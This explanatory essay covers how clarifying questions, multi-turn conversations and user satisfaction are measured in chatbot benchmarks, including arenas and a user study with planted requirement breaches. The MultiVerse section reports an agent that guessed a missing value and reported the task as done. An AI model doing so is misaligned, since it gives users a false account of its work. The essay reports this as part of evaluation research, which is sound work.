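Suppose the child refuses fish and the parent's prompt doesn't mention it. The chatbot could begin in three ways:

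| First message | User turns before the first plan | First plan | User turns until a usable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there anything your child won't eat?" | 1 | no fish | 1 |
| "Should each row have one dinner?" | 1 | fish on Tuesday | 2 |
| A complete plan | 0 | fish on Tuesday | 1 |

If a test stops at the first plan, the immediate plan ranks first and the two questions tie. Counting turns until the plan is usable distinguishes the useful question from the needless one, but the useful question then ties with the immediate plan, even though the parent may not notice the fish until after buying it. A fair score has to combine the number of turns with the result.

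### Two films with the same title

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduced RegretBench, which combines the two in a single reward. It has 6,664 ambiguous requests, most of them factual questions. One asks for the main actors in the film Red Dust, a title that several films share. Suppose the list of possible meanings contains the 1932 film with Clark Gable and the 2004 film with Hilary Swank. The test picks one at random as the hidden intent, which is what the simulated user means, and then runs a conversation:

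1. The model either answers or asks a question in its own words. It can ask up to five.
2. Software matches the question to one of the details that separate the possible meanings, here the year. A question that fits none of them counts as unsupported.
3. GPT-5 Nano, playing the user, replies according to the hidden intent, for example with "the 2004 one".
4. The software updates its record of which meanings are still likely, and the model takes its next turn.

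"Which year did it come out?" would settle the matter, while "Do you like old films?" would probably count as unsupported. The reward for the whole conversation is

$$R = U - C - P.$$

$U$ is 1 if the final answer matches the hidden intent and 0 if it doesn't. $C$ is a cost that grows with the number of tokens the model writes. $P$ adds up penalties, such as those for asking unsupported questions, asking when the meaning is already clear, and reaching the limit without answering.

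### Equal success, unequal reward

GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning almost equally often, but GPT 4.1 asked 1.20 questions per request and Scout asked 2.14. Their average rewards were

$$\text{GPT 4.1: } 0.7930-0.1134-0.0211\approx 0.658,$$
$$\text{Llama 4 Scout: } 0.7952-0.2193-0.1373\approx 0.439.$$

Slightly more than half of the gap comes from penalties, so besides asking more questions than GPT 4.1, Scout asked more that failed to help.

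| Model | Right meaning | Questions | Cost | Penalties | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.140 | 0.041 | 0.659 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.113 | 0.021 | 0.658 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reasoning | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.103 | 0.026 | 0.624 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.139 | 0.071 | 0.565 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, no reasoning | 63.9% | 0.96 | 0.126 | 0.048 | 0.466 |
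| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.219 | 0.137 | 0.439 |

Counting only turns would rank Qwen 3.5 Flash first among these six, although it was wrong more than a third of the time. Ranking by success rate alone would put Scout second.

Ta and colleagues also compare each model with a planner, a program that chooses from a ready-made list of useful questions. They calculate two further scores for each request:

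$$\text{regret}=R_{\text{planner}}-R_{\text{model}},\qquad \text{normalized regret}=\frac{R_{\text{planner}}-R_{\text{model}}}{R_{\text{planner}}-R_{\text{guess}}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{guess}}$ is the reward for the best immediate answer, without any questions. (A small minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero.)

GPT 4.1's average regret is 0.337 and Scout's is 0.557. Adding each figure to the model's reward gives about 0.996, which must be the planner's average reward. Since no reward can exceed 1, the planner almost always finds the right meaning and loses almost no reward by asking questions. Regret is therefore close to 1 minus the reward and adds little information beyond it.

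Normalized regret is more informative because 0 means the model did as well as the planner and 1 means it did no better than an immediate guess. GPT 4.1 scored 0.58 and Scout scored 0.97. These figures imply that an immediate guess would earn roughly 0.42. Scout found the right meaning about twice as often as an immediate guess would, but its words and penalties cancelled nearly all of the benefit.

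### Difficult users and shoppers

The simulated user in the main test is cooperative. Two models also faced a vague user, who leaves things out, and a contradictory one, who sometimes gives conflicting information:

| Model | User | Right meaning | Questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, reasoning | cooperative | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.566 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, reasoning | vague | 67.1% | 1.98 | 0.433 |
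| Qwen 3.5 Flash, reasoning | contradictory | 67.1% | 2.33 | 0.400 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | cooperative | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.565 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | vague | 77.4% | 2.03 | 0.529 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | contradictory | 76.9% | 2.47 | 0.490 |

The two models tie with the cooperative user, but Maverick is about 0.09 ahead with each of the other users. Testing only with cooperative users would miss this difference. Part of the lower reward isn't due to the model, though, because the penalties also cover unclear replies from the user.

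In 377 of the requests, the user is shopping and several products fit the description. Maverick earned 0.470 on these, Qwen 0.428 and Grok 4.1 Fast −0.065. Their normalized regrets were 0.99, 1.07 and 2.01, so none of them did clearly better than an immediate guess.

The models' success rates must have been much higher than their rewards. Penalties can't be negative, so a model's success rate is at least its reward plus its cost. Maverick therefore chose the right product at least 78% of the time, Qwen at least 71% and Grok at least 52%. Grok's reward fell below zero mainly because its messages cost 0.58 per conversation.

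### Charging for words or for effort

Ta and colleagues penalize the model for the tokens it writes, which is a poor measure of the user's effort. "Which one?" gets a small penalty, but the user has to work out what the options are. "Do you mean the 1932 film with Clark Gable or the 2004 one with Hilary Swank?" gets a larger penalty, though it is easier to answer. The words the user has to write add no penalty, while a wordy final answer lowers the reward even if the model asked no questions.

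K2-Think V2 is an extreme case. It asked 3.4 times as many questions as GPT 4.1, but its cost was 40 times as high. Although it found the right meaning 74% of the time, its average reward was below −4. Its cost was probably so high because its long reasoning counts as part of its messages, though an app could hide that text from the user. (The printed figures for K2-Think V2 disagree by 0.08, which is too little to matter here.)

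A simpler method is to charge a fixed price for each question and ignore the number of words. If $s$ is the success rate, $q$ the average number of questions and $c$ the price of one question, the score is

$$s - c\,q.$$

A price of 0.10 means that one question is as bad as a ten-point drop in the chance of a right answer. In the block game with Literal Lisa and Pragmatic Pia, a question cost 5 points and the difference between right and wrong was 20, which corresponds to a price of 0.25. The same results look different at these two prices:

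| Model | RegretBench reward | 0.10 per question | 0.25 per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| GPT 4.1 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reasoning | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, no reasoning | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Immediate guess (approximate) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

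With the lower penalty per question, all six models clearly beat an immediate guess, but with the higher one, half of them would do better not to ask. The right penalty depends on the task. A question about nut allergies is worth asking even if it annoys the parent, while a question about a film's release year may not be. An evaluator should publish the success rate and the number of questions separately, so that readers can apply their own penalty.

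The planner has a different weakness, which is that it isn't a true optimum. Ta and colleagues caution that it works with the benchmark's own list of meanings and questions instead of free conversation. Still, its reward of 0.996 is more likely to be an impossible standard than a low one, because the planner doesn't have to write the sentences that a model is penalized for.

The requests also favour asking, because all of them are ambiguous, each meaning is equally likely, and a cooperative user nearly always knows the answer. In one sample dialogue, the user asks where the City-County Building is, the model asks which city, and the user replies "Salt Lake City". A real person asking that question may not know the city.

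For the film question, the model could name both casts in one sentence and save the user a turn, but RegretBench requires it to choose one meaning.

### AskBench: missing details and false claims

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) recorded the questions a model failed to ask separately from the needless ones it asked. Its benchmark, AskBench, has 800 items based on exam-style questions with known answers. For half of them, a language model removed or blurred details. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, and asks for a diagnosis based on his heart trace. The altered version mentions only a patient with chest pain and a trace. Its rubric lists the missing details as the age, medical history, sudden onset and pattern on the trace.

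The other half keep every detail but add confident false claims, which the rubric requires the model to correct. In both halves, a judge reads each message from the model and decides whether it is a question or a final answer. If it is a question, the judge plays the user and reveals only what the model asked for. If it is an answer, the judge compares it with the correct one. The model can send at most three messages, and the last must be an answer.

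Accuracy is the share of correct final answers. Coverage is the share of conversations in which the model dealt with every rubric item before answering. The redundant-question rate is the share in which it asked at least one more question after that. All figures are in per cent:

| Model | Missing details: accuracy | Coverage | Redundant | False claims: accuracy | Coverage | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
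| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 84.0 | 74.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 73.0 | 60.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2 | 21.4 | 0.3 | 44.3 | 18.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on missing details | 61.5 | 67.9 | 3.0 | 62.8 | 64.1 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on false claims | 61.7 | 80.7 | 14.1 | 54.8 | 89.4 | 46.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely asked for everything that was missing, yet it answered 56.7% of those items correctly. It therefore got at least 44% of the items right without some detail that the rubric lists as necessary. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since at least some of the items are multiple choice, but others suggest that the missing detail didn't matter. A model that doesn't ask for such a detail saves the user a turn but gets a lower coverage score.

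The zeros for redundant questions are also less impressive than they look. A question counts as redundant only after the model has dealt with every rubric item, so a pointless question at the start of the conversation wouldn't count. Gemini and GPT-4.1 seldom dealt with every item when details were missing.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises with coverage. That holds for items with missing details, but not for items with false claims. On the latter, the model trained on false claims had the highest coverage but was less accurate than the model trained on missing details. It also asked redundant questions in nearly half of its conversations. The training reward probably encouraged this, because it deducted only 0.8 points for a question that addressed no rubric item, but 2 points for a final answer before the last turn.

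A stricter version of the test allows exactly one question and then one answer. Gemini's accuracy on the false claims fell from 84% to 1%, because it broke the rules by answering straight away in 387 of 400 cases. The drop shows that Gemini didn't follow the protocol, not that its answers were wrong, and a user would be pleased to get a correct answer in the first message.

To find out whether a model asks too often, a test also needs requests that are already clear. Zhao and colleagues borrowed some from another benchmark, IN3. The untrained Qwen model answered all of them directly, while its two trained versions answered only 62.5% and 50% directly. But the reported shares are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight clear requests.

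### Using the answer

Even a well-chosen clarifying question wastes a turn if the model ignores the reply. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on conversations about company accounts. In one conversation, a user asks for the net sales of a product category without giving a year. Training raised the share of ambiguous questions on which the models asked for clarification from 0.3% to 68% for Llama and from 5.3% to 71% for Qwen.

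The trained models' answers improved much less. When they asked for clarification on an ambiguous question, Llama's final answer was correct only 28% of the time and Qwen's only 18%. Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is now answering correctly after asking, rather than deciding whether to ask.

The low figures have other causes too. If a model asked about the wrong thing, the simulated user replied "irrelevant", so some failures came from bad questions rather than ignored replies. Even when nothing was ambiguous, only 38% and 36% of the models' answers were correct. Their accuracy was about 10 and 18 percentage points lower on the ambiguous questions. A cleaner test would insert the right question and the user's reply into the conversation, then check only the final answer. Both models are old and small, so newer ones may use replies better.

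### A prompt in pieces

Users often supply the missing details without being asked, one message at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what this does to the result. They took 600 complete prompts for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and maths. A language model proposed how to cut each one into pieces, and the researchers checked and edited the cuts. One maths problem became five messages:

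1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers after the fourth message will say three hours and then have to revise its answer. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the problem per message, choosing the piece that best fit the conversation.

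Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, than with the complete prompt. GPT-4.1's average score over the six tasks, for example, fell about 27 points, from 76.2 to 49.0, and its average relative drop was 38%.

Rewording the prompts explains little of this, since the models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received all the pieces as a bullet list in a single message. The scoring also favours the longer conversations. A conversation gets credit for its best answer, while a complete prompt allows only one attempt, as Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version of the paper.

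The models mostly became less reliable rather than less capable. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its good and bad runs on the same prompt more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and then stuck to their earlier answers. This may explain why scores didn't fall as conversations grew in ComplexIF, where a strong model had written the earlier replies.

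On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete prompts and 59.1 when it received them in pieces over several messages. Adding a final message that repeated all the pieces raised the score from 59.1 to 76.6, while putting the same pieces into a single first message gave 90.9. Users are therefore better off starting a new chat with all the details than repeating them in the old one, and either option takes one extra turn.

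### The same test on newer models

Newer models have improved only slightly. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The new figure appears to use the bullet list as its baseline instead of the original prompt. Measured the same way, the older models' drop would be about 36%, so the improvement may be only half as large as it looks.

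In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues ran the six tasks on five models, most of them more recent, and scored only the final reply. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 percentage points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, both less than the older GPT-4o, which lost 19.3. But DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4, so newer models don't always lose less. These figures aren't comparable with the 39%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also reports a drop on questions that require combining several facts, even when the model can look up documents.

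Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the problem. They replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the final reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of the failed conversations then succeeded, and 15% of the successful ones failed. The average gain over all six tasks was only 2.7 points, with large gains for tool calls and a loss for programming, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. Some of the failed conversations would have succeeded anyway if the model had tried again with its earlier replies intact.

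Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, partly blame the simulated user, who never corrects a wrong assumption. On four tasks, GPT-5.2 scored about 91% with complete prompts but 48.5% when the prompts came in pieces. Having a second model rewrite the whole conversation as one complete request raised the score to 72.6% without an extra user turn.

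Liu and colleagues argue that the original conversations lack the information needed to tell what the user wants, so better models alone can't solve the problem. The bullet-list result is evidence against this, because the same pieces of information are enough when given together. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also reports that training a model on its own answers to full prompts can largely close the gap. However, a real user would probably object to a wrong assumption, so such mistakes may last to the end more often in the simulation than in real conversations.

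### Agents that never ask

Failing to ask a question matters more when a model acts for the user than when it only answers. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents in simulated versions of 35 services, including Gmail and Slack. In one task, a user wants to reschedule a family dinner, but her preferred time isn't in any of her apps, so the agent has to ask her.

One hundred of the tasks followed this pattern. The agents were instructed to search the apps first and ask for anything they couldn't find. The simulated user gave details only when the agent asked for them or stated a wrong value. Twelve models attempted each task three times under five harnesses, programs that connect a model to its tools and manage its work.

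In 29.5% of these 18,000 attempts, the agent finished without a reply from the user. Only 4.7% of those succeeded, compared with 50.5% of the attempts with at least one reply. The successes without a reply usually happened because a default choice or a clue in the apps happened to match what the user wanted. Scoring agents by the number of extra user turns would give all the attempts without a reply a perfect score.

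The 46-point difference suggests that asking a question was well worth the user's time, even with a large penalty per question. It probably overstates the effect of asking, because the models that asked most may also have been better at the rest of the task. GPT-6 Astra got a reply in 96.2% of its attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%. If attempts without a reply had succeeded as often as those with one, overall success would have risen from about 37% to 50.5%.

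A reply from the user also doesn't prove that the agent asked the right question. Claude Fable 5 requested the missing information in 22 of 30 sampled first messages. In others, it had guessed a value and reported that the task was done.

The harness can affect whether a model asks a clarifying question. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the user for the missing information when it ran in a simple loop, but under the OpenClaw harness it made more than 150 tool calls searching the apps for something that only the user knew.

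## An experiment with 180 people: satisfied users and broken requirements

RegretBench and similar tests penalize each clarifying question, but they don't measure whether real people find the exchange easy or satisfying. To measure user-friendliness, researchers usually have people rate a reply or choose between two. HELM Instruct, the source of the two answers about smelly gym shoes, was an early attempt to rate user-friendliness separately from content. In it, Zhang and colleagues had every evaluator answer a separate multiple-choice question about each of five qualities, from helpfulness to harmlessness.

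A reply can be easy to understand but unhelpful. In one sample, a user asked how to make a good campfire, and a model from the company Cohere replied in one sentence that the type of wood, the size of the fire and its location are important.

The two judges, early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, gave most replies 5 out of 5 for understandability, while human raters gave lower marks more often. This may partly explain why the evaluators disagreed so much about that criterion. When most marks are 5, the correlation can be low even if people and models judge clarity in the same way. The judges' marks were closest to people's on harmlessness and completeness.

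Some newer judges still have difficulty rating understandability. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that it was the least reliable criterion on one set of conversations, although judges were consistent on every criterion for a set of news summaries. More detailed instructions made the judges' marks steadier.

### Four criteria or one impression

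People's answers may not be independent even when each quality has its own question. A parent who likes the noodles may also rate the table as clearer and the tone as friendlier. This is a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every rating.

An older collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries shows how strong the effect can be. Three experts and five crowd workers marked each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared each group's marks for one criterion with its marks for another. They used a coefficient that is 1 when the marks are identical, 0 when they match no better than chance, and negative when they differ systematically. They did the same for two judges:

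| Source of the marks | Average over six pairs of criteria | Highest pair | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.52 | −0.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.53 | −0.42 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.06 | 0.28 | −0.30 |

Haldar and colleagues conclude that the crowd workers came close to marking the same thing four times, and that the judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts. But the judges received a separate prompt for each criterion, which helped them keep the criteria apart. The coefficient also falls when one criterion gets higher marks than another. The experts' median mark for fluency was 5 on 86% of the summaries, while about half got 3 or less for coherence. Some of the experts' apparent precision therefore comes from the summaries, which were mostly fluent but often badly organised.

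The judges also grouped the criteria differently from the experts, and their marks for fluency matched the experts' particularly poorly. Gemma 3 gave the same fluency mark as the experts on only 13% of the summaries and Qwen3.5 on 25%, and most of the mismatched marks were lower. The definition of fluency mentions capitalisation errors, and all the summaries are in lower case. The judges may have applied the definition literally and lowered their marks for the missing capitals, which the experts evidently didn't do.

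Which people a judge agrees with matters too. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that, on the same summaries, one judge's marks correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with experts' marks but only 0.03 to 0.07 with crowd workers' marks. The crowd's combined marks were reliable, so random noise doesn't explain the gap. A parent reading a dinner plan isn't an expert on summaries, so a judge that agrees with experts may be a poor guide to what the parent finds easy to read.

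LLM judges also show halo effects. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. When a model gave all its marks for an essay in one call, the marks reflected a common impression of the essay. Using a separate call for each criterion halved this effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models showed a stronger halo effect than trained human raters.

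### Votes for long answers

Many public rankings don't use separate marks at all. In an arena, a user sends a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators then estimate a strength $\beta$ for each model from thousands of votes. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the calculation:

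$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 d_1+\dots+\gamma_S d_S\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $d_s$ is the difference between the two replies in one feature of style, such as length or the number of headings, and $\gamma_s$ measures how closely votes follow that feature. For length, the researchers divide the difference in word count by the combined length. A 20-word difference therefore counts as 0.33 between replies of 40 and 20 words, but only 0.02 between replies of 520 and 500 words.

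Length mattered more than any other feature of style. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena's April 2025 follow-up, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, reported a coefficient of 0.238 for length, about eight times the largest formatting coefficient.

In the follow-up, replies with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and replies with a very negative tone beat neutral ones 54% of the time. One reply that a model labelled very negative answered a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. It said bluntly that this had never happened and that the question was nonsense, which is a better answer than politely trying to supply a date. Some of the apparent preference for a tone may therefore be a preference for the content that comes with it.

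Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another voting site, where replies 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time and replies 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th place to 10th. Users also tended to prefer replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate the wait with more careful thought.

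The largest recent analysis uses 137,293 votes from compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, estimated the associations of 13 features together, after allowing for which model wrote each reply. If two models are otherwise evenly matched, an advantage of one standard deviation in a feature changes the chance of winning as follows:

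| Feature | Change in win odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Bold type | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |

These advantages are small, but many models are so close that the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 by at least ten places. On the arena's live ranking in July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th on raw votes and 1st after adjustment for length and formatting.

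Longer replies can win because they are more complete, so the adjusted ranking shouldn't be treated as the true one. The French votes are consistent with this. Extra length went with a 44.6% increase in the odds of winning when replies were short, but only 6.3% when they were already long. If voters only liked the look of a longer reply, it isn't obvious why extra length would matter so much less in long replies. Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with an index of model capabilities for 38 models. The correlation was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment, so adjusting for style didn't bring the ranking closer to measured ability.

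Some voters probably choose by appearance. The operators acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026) that some users may not read both replies carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. The advantage of bold type fell from 15.8% to 3.1% when people had exchanged more than one message with the models before voting. But users decide whether to continue, so those who did may differ from the rest in other ways.

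Replacing voters with language-model judges doesn't solve the problem. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer of two summaries about 74% of the time when they reached a decision, although the winners were only 13 to 14 words longer on average. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares judges with people on 30 pairs of texts, one in markdown, the code for headings and bold type, and one in plain prose. Two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, and four of the five judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. With only 60 human verdicts, the 57% could easily be chance, but the gaps between those judges and the people are harder to dismiss.

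For structured prompts, these preferences can favor responses that break a requirement. If a parent asks for a plan of at most 120 words, a voter may still prefer a 200-word plan to one within the limit because it has more detail.

### What people expect of a model

Ratings can also depend on what people believe about a model before they use it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each do three tasks with one of six models. Beforehand, each person read a page that described the model either accurately or as a stronger or weaker one. One task was a structured prompt for a job application message. The message had to refer to the job description, address "Dr. Rogers", end with the name "J. Doe" and sound as if a person had written it.

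People who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. How the model was described had no effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended only on the model itself. Changes in people's ratings were related to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt, but not to how good the work was.

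That contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Users reported their expectations, confidence and ratings in questionnaires, and one person's answers tend to be correlated. The quality score came from GPT-5, which graded only three products per person. Still, a user's rating of a chatbot evidently depends on more than its replies.

### A door lock and two questions

Clarifying questions can also influence how people see a reply. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, who each worked through three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds for cycling, getting a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, finding an apartment, buying a car and arranging a dinner for friends. A written brief listed the requirements and stayed on the screen. Half the people received a reply straight away, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

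Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the brief left open. The smart lock looked like this:

| Part | Requirement in the brief | Open preference |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | a keypad at the door | a new lock, or keep the existing deadbolt |
| Installation | finished within one week | do it yourself, or have someone fit it |
| Guest access | available for all eleven of a neighbour's cat-sitting visits | a code that always works, or approval for each day |

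The two questions covered the preferences in two of the three parts. The researchers then had to break a requirement while still using the participant's answer. Otherwise, people might have rejected a reply because it ignored their answer, and the study couldn't have shown whether they had checked the brief.

They solved this by preparing four paragraphs for each part. Each of the two preferences had one paragraph that kept the requirement and one that broke it. For example, if a participant wanted to install the lock personally, both paragraphs for that preference recommended doing so. Installation could be finished within five days in the first, but the mounting bracket took two weeks to arrive in the second. The second paragraph therefore followed the answer the participant had just given and broke only the deadline in the brief.

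The breach involving earbuds was more dangerous. The brief required earbuds that let outside sound through. A cyclist who didn't want to risk losing an earbud got a pair with hooks that hold them in place, but their noise cancelling blocked the sound of traffic.

Every participant saw one reply that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. For participants who answered questions, one breach was in a part that a question had covered and the other was in the part without a question. The instructions told people to compare each reply with the requirements but didn't mention that there would be errors. Participants then chose either to use the reply unchanged or to select the parts they wanted changed and write a request.

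Zheng and colleagues used broken requirements because factual errors were too hard for participants to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error.

### Happier and less careful

These were the main results:

| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | yes |
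| Feeling that it understood what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | yes |
| Need to double-check the replies (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | yes |
| Time spent reading the reply | 81 s | 55 s | yes |
| Sound replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | yes |
| Flawed replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | yes |
| Flawed replies where the person named the breach | 38% | 30% | no |
| Flawed replies where the person later reported noticing it | 50% | 40% | no |

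People who answered questions were more satisfied, but they read faster and let more breaches through. The groups didn't differ significantly in their general trust in the assistant or in how often they opened the sources behind a recommendation. Those who answered questions may also have noticed and named the breach less often, but 180 people may have been too few to establish this.

The questions made people more likely to accept both sound replies (up 15 points) and flawed ones (up 13 points), without making them noticeably worse at telling the two apart.

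For flawed replies, the location of the breach made a large difference:

| Where the breach was | Accepted unchanged | Breach named |
|---|---|---|
| Part that a question had covered | 60% | 23% |
| Part without a question | 43% | 37% |
| Any part, when nobody asked questions | 39% | 38% |

People accepted breaches on matters the assistant hadn't asked about roughly as often as the group that got no questions accepted breaches. Almost all the extra acceptance was in the parts that people had just discussed with the assistant. In the dinner example, the chatbot might ask what the child refuses to eat, get the answer "fish", and write a plan without fish but with satay noodles. The parent sees that the fish is gone, feels that the question of food is settled, and doesn't think of the peanuts in the satay.

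The questions also had a benefit. Participants requested changes to 40% of replies after answering questions, compared with 54% without them, and requests based on personal preference fell from 19% to 11%. If we only counted extra user turns, the whole drop would look like an improvement. Part of it was, because some replies already suited the user, but the rest came from users not complaining about problems that a more careful reader would have noticed.

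Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often replies are flawed. Suppose a share $f$ of them break a requirement, and overlooking a breach is $k$ times as bad as having to send one more message. Using the differences in acceptance from the experiment, and ignoring the effort of answering the questions, asking is worthwhile if

$$15(1-f) > 13\,k f.$$

If $k$ is 10, asking the model is worthwhile only if fewer than about 10% of its replies are flawed. In the experiment, two thirds were flawed. For a user with a nut allergy, $k$ would be far higher, so almost none of the replies could be flawed.

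### Why people checked less

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make people feel that they and the assistant have settled that part of the task. Or a paragraph that matches their choice may look so well considered that they skim it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because people who answered questions also got replies that matched their answers, while the other group got replies based on a preference chosen at random. Another group could receive replies tailored to preferences they had stated days earlier, without being asked any questions in the conversation. If those people also checked less, the tailoring would be responsible.

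People who had answered the questions may have read faster partly because they had already thought about the options. That familiarity doesn't explain as easily why they felt less need to double-check.

Of the 180 participants, 143 said that they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI, but this didn't seem to protect them much from accepting flawed paragraphs. Participants kept the flawed paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the problem, compared with 90% where they said they had only suspected something was wrong and 92% where they said they had noticed nothing. They were asked what they had noticed after the researchers had explained the breaches, so some may have remembered noticing more than they really did.

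The setting limits how far the numbers apply elsewhere. The replies were prepared texts of about 200 words, there were always two questions, and nobody had to use the lock or the earbuds afterwards. The requirements also came from a brief, and a participant is more likely to overlook a line about mounting brackets than a parent is to forget a child's allergy. On the other hand, participants had the requirements next to the reply and an instruction to compare the two, which real chatbot users usually don't have.

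### What a satisfaction rating leaves out

Participants rated their satisfaction before they learned about the planted breaches. Real users are usually in the same position when an app asks for a rating, because the missing bracket or the peanuts only become a problem later. Participants did rate flawed replies less useful than sound ones, by 0.35 points out of 7, but the group that accepted more breaches was also more satisfied with the assistant. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would conclude that the questions were a clear success. Looking only at the accepted breaches would hide the fact that people felt better understood and had fewer changes to request.

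Satisfaction and success can be almost unrelated when an AI agent carries out a task for a user. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel rated conversations with such agents for satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return. None of the five ratings had a correlation stronger than 0.17 with task completion. Of the conversations the panel rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed. That percentage is a less general finding than the weak correlations. It depends heavily on how hard the tasks were, because satisfying conversations will fail about as often as the others if ratings are unrelated to success.

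Conversely, an assistant can complete a task without meeting the user's needs. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests 20 assistants with simulated users who differ in how they want to be helped. One wants a hint before the full solution, and another wants a brief recommendation and then a chance to respond. Among 4,594 conversations in which the assistant completed the task, 43.8% left at least one of these needs partly or wholly unmet. The assistants did best on the tasks of a self-doubting user, averaging 79 out of 100, but scored only 37 for meeting that user's needs. This user wanted the assistant to check a doubtful fact against the account or order record, so a correct result without that check still left the need unmet.

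Developers could plant breaches in their own tests, so that they know in advance what a careful user should find. For a meal-planning app, they could add nuts to a few plans that nobody is going to cook, then record how satisfied the parents are and how many object.
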